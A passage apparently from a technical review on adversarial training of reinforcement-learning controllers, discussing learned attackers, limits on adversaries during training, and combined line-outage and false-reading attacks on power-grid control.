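The lessons about choosing opponents transfer more easily because they don't depend on how the attacker causes damage. In simulation, the humanoid controller trained on random disturbances coped well with them but failed every time against the learned attacker, much as Pan and colleagues found with line attacks. The forgetting in the wind-farm experiment supports the earlier advice to keep attack-free episodes and older attackers in training. All of these studies also tested their controllers under at least one disturbance absent from training, and the double-pendulum results show how quickly an advantage can shrink under such disturbances.

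Developers could also adapt the limits on the adversary. A line attacker could be penalised for each hour that it keeps a line out, or receive a smaller reward for attacking a grid that is already overloaded. Either might prevent what happened in van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, where the grid failed too soon for the controller to learn much. These limits should apply only during training, so that in the final test the attacker is free to strike at the worst moment the attack specification allows.

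A real attacker might also combine the two kinds of attack, for example by disconnecting a line and continuing to report its old flow. Smoothness penalties and training on false readings could then help alongside training on outages. A tester who combines the attacks should feed the false readings to the runtime check as well as the policy. Otherwise, the check would use correct data that the operator wouldn't have.
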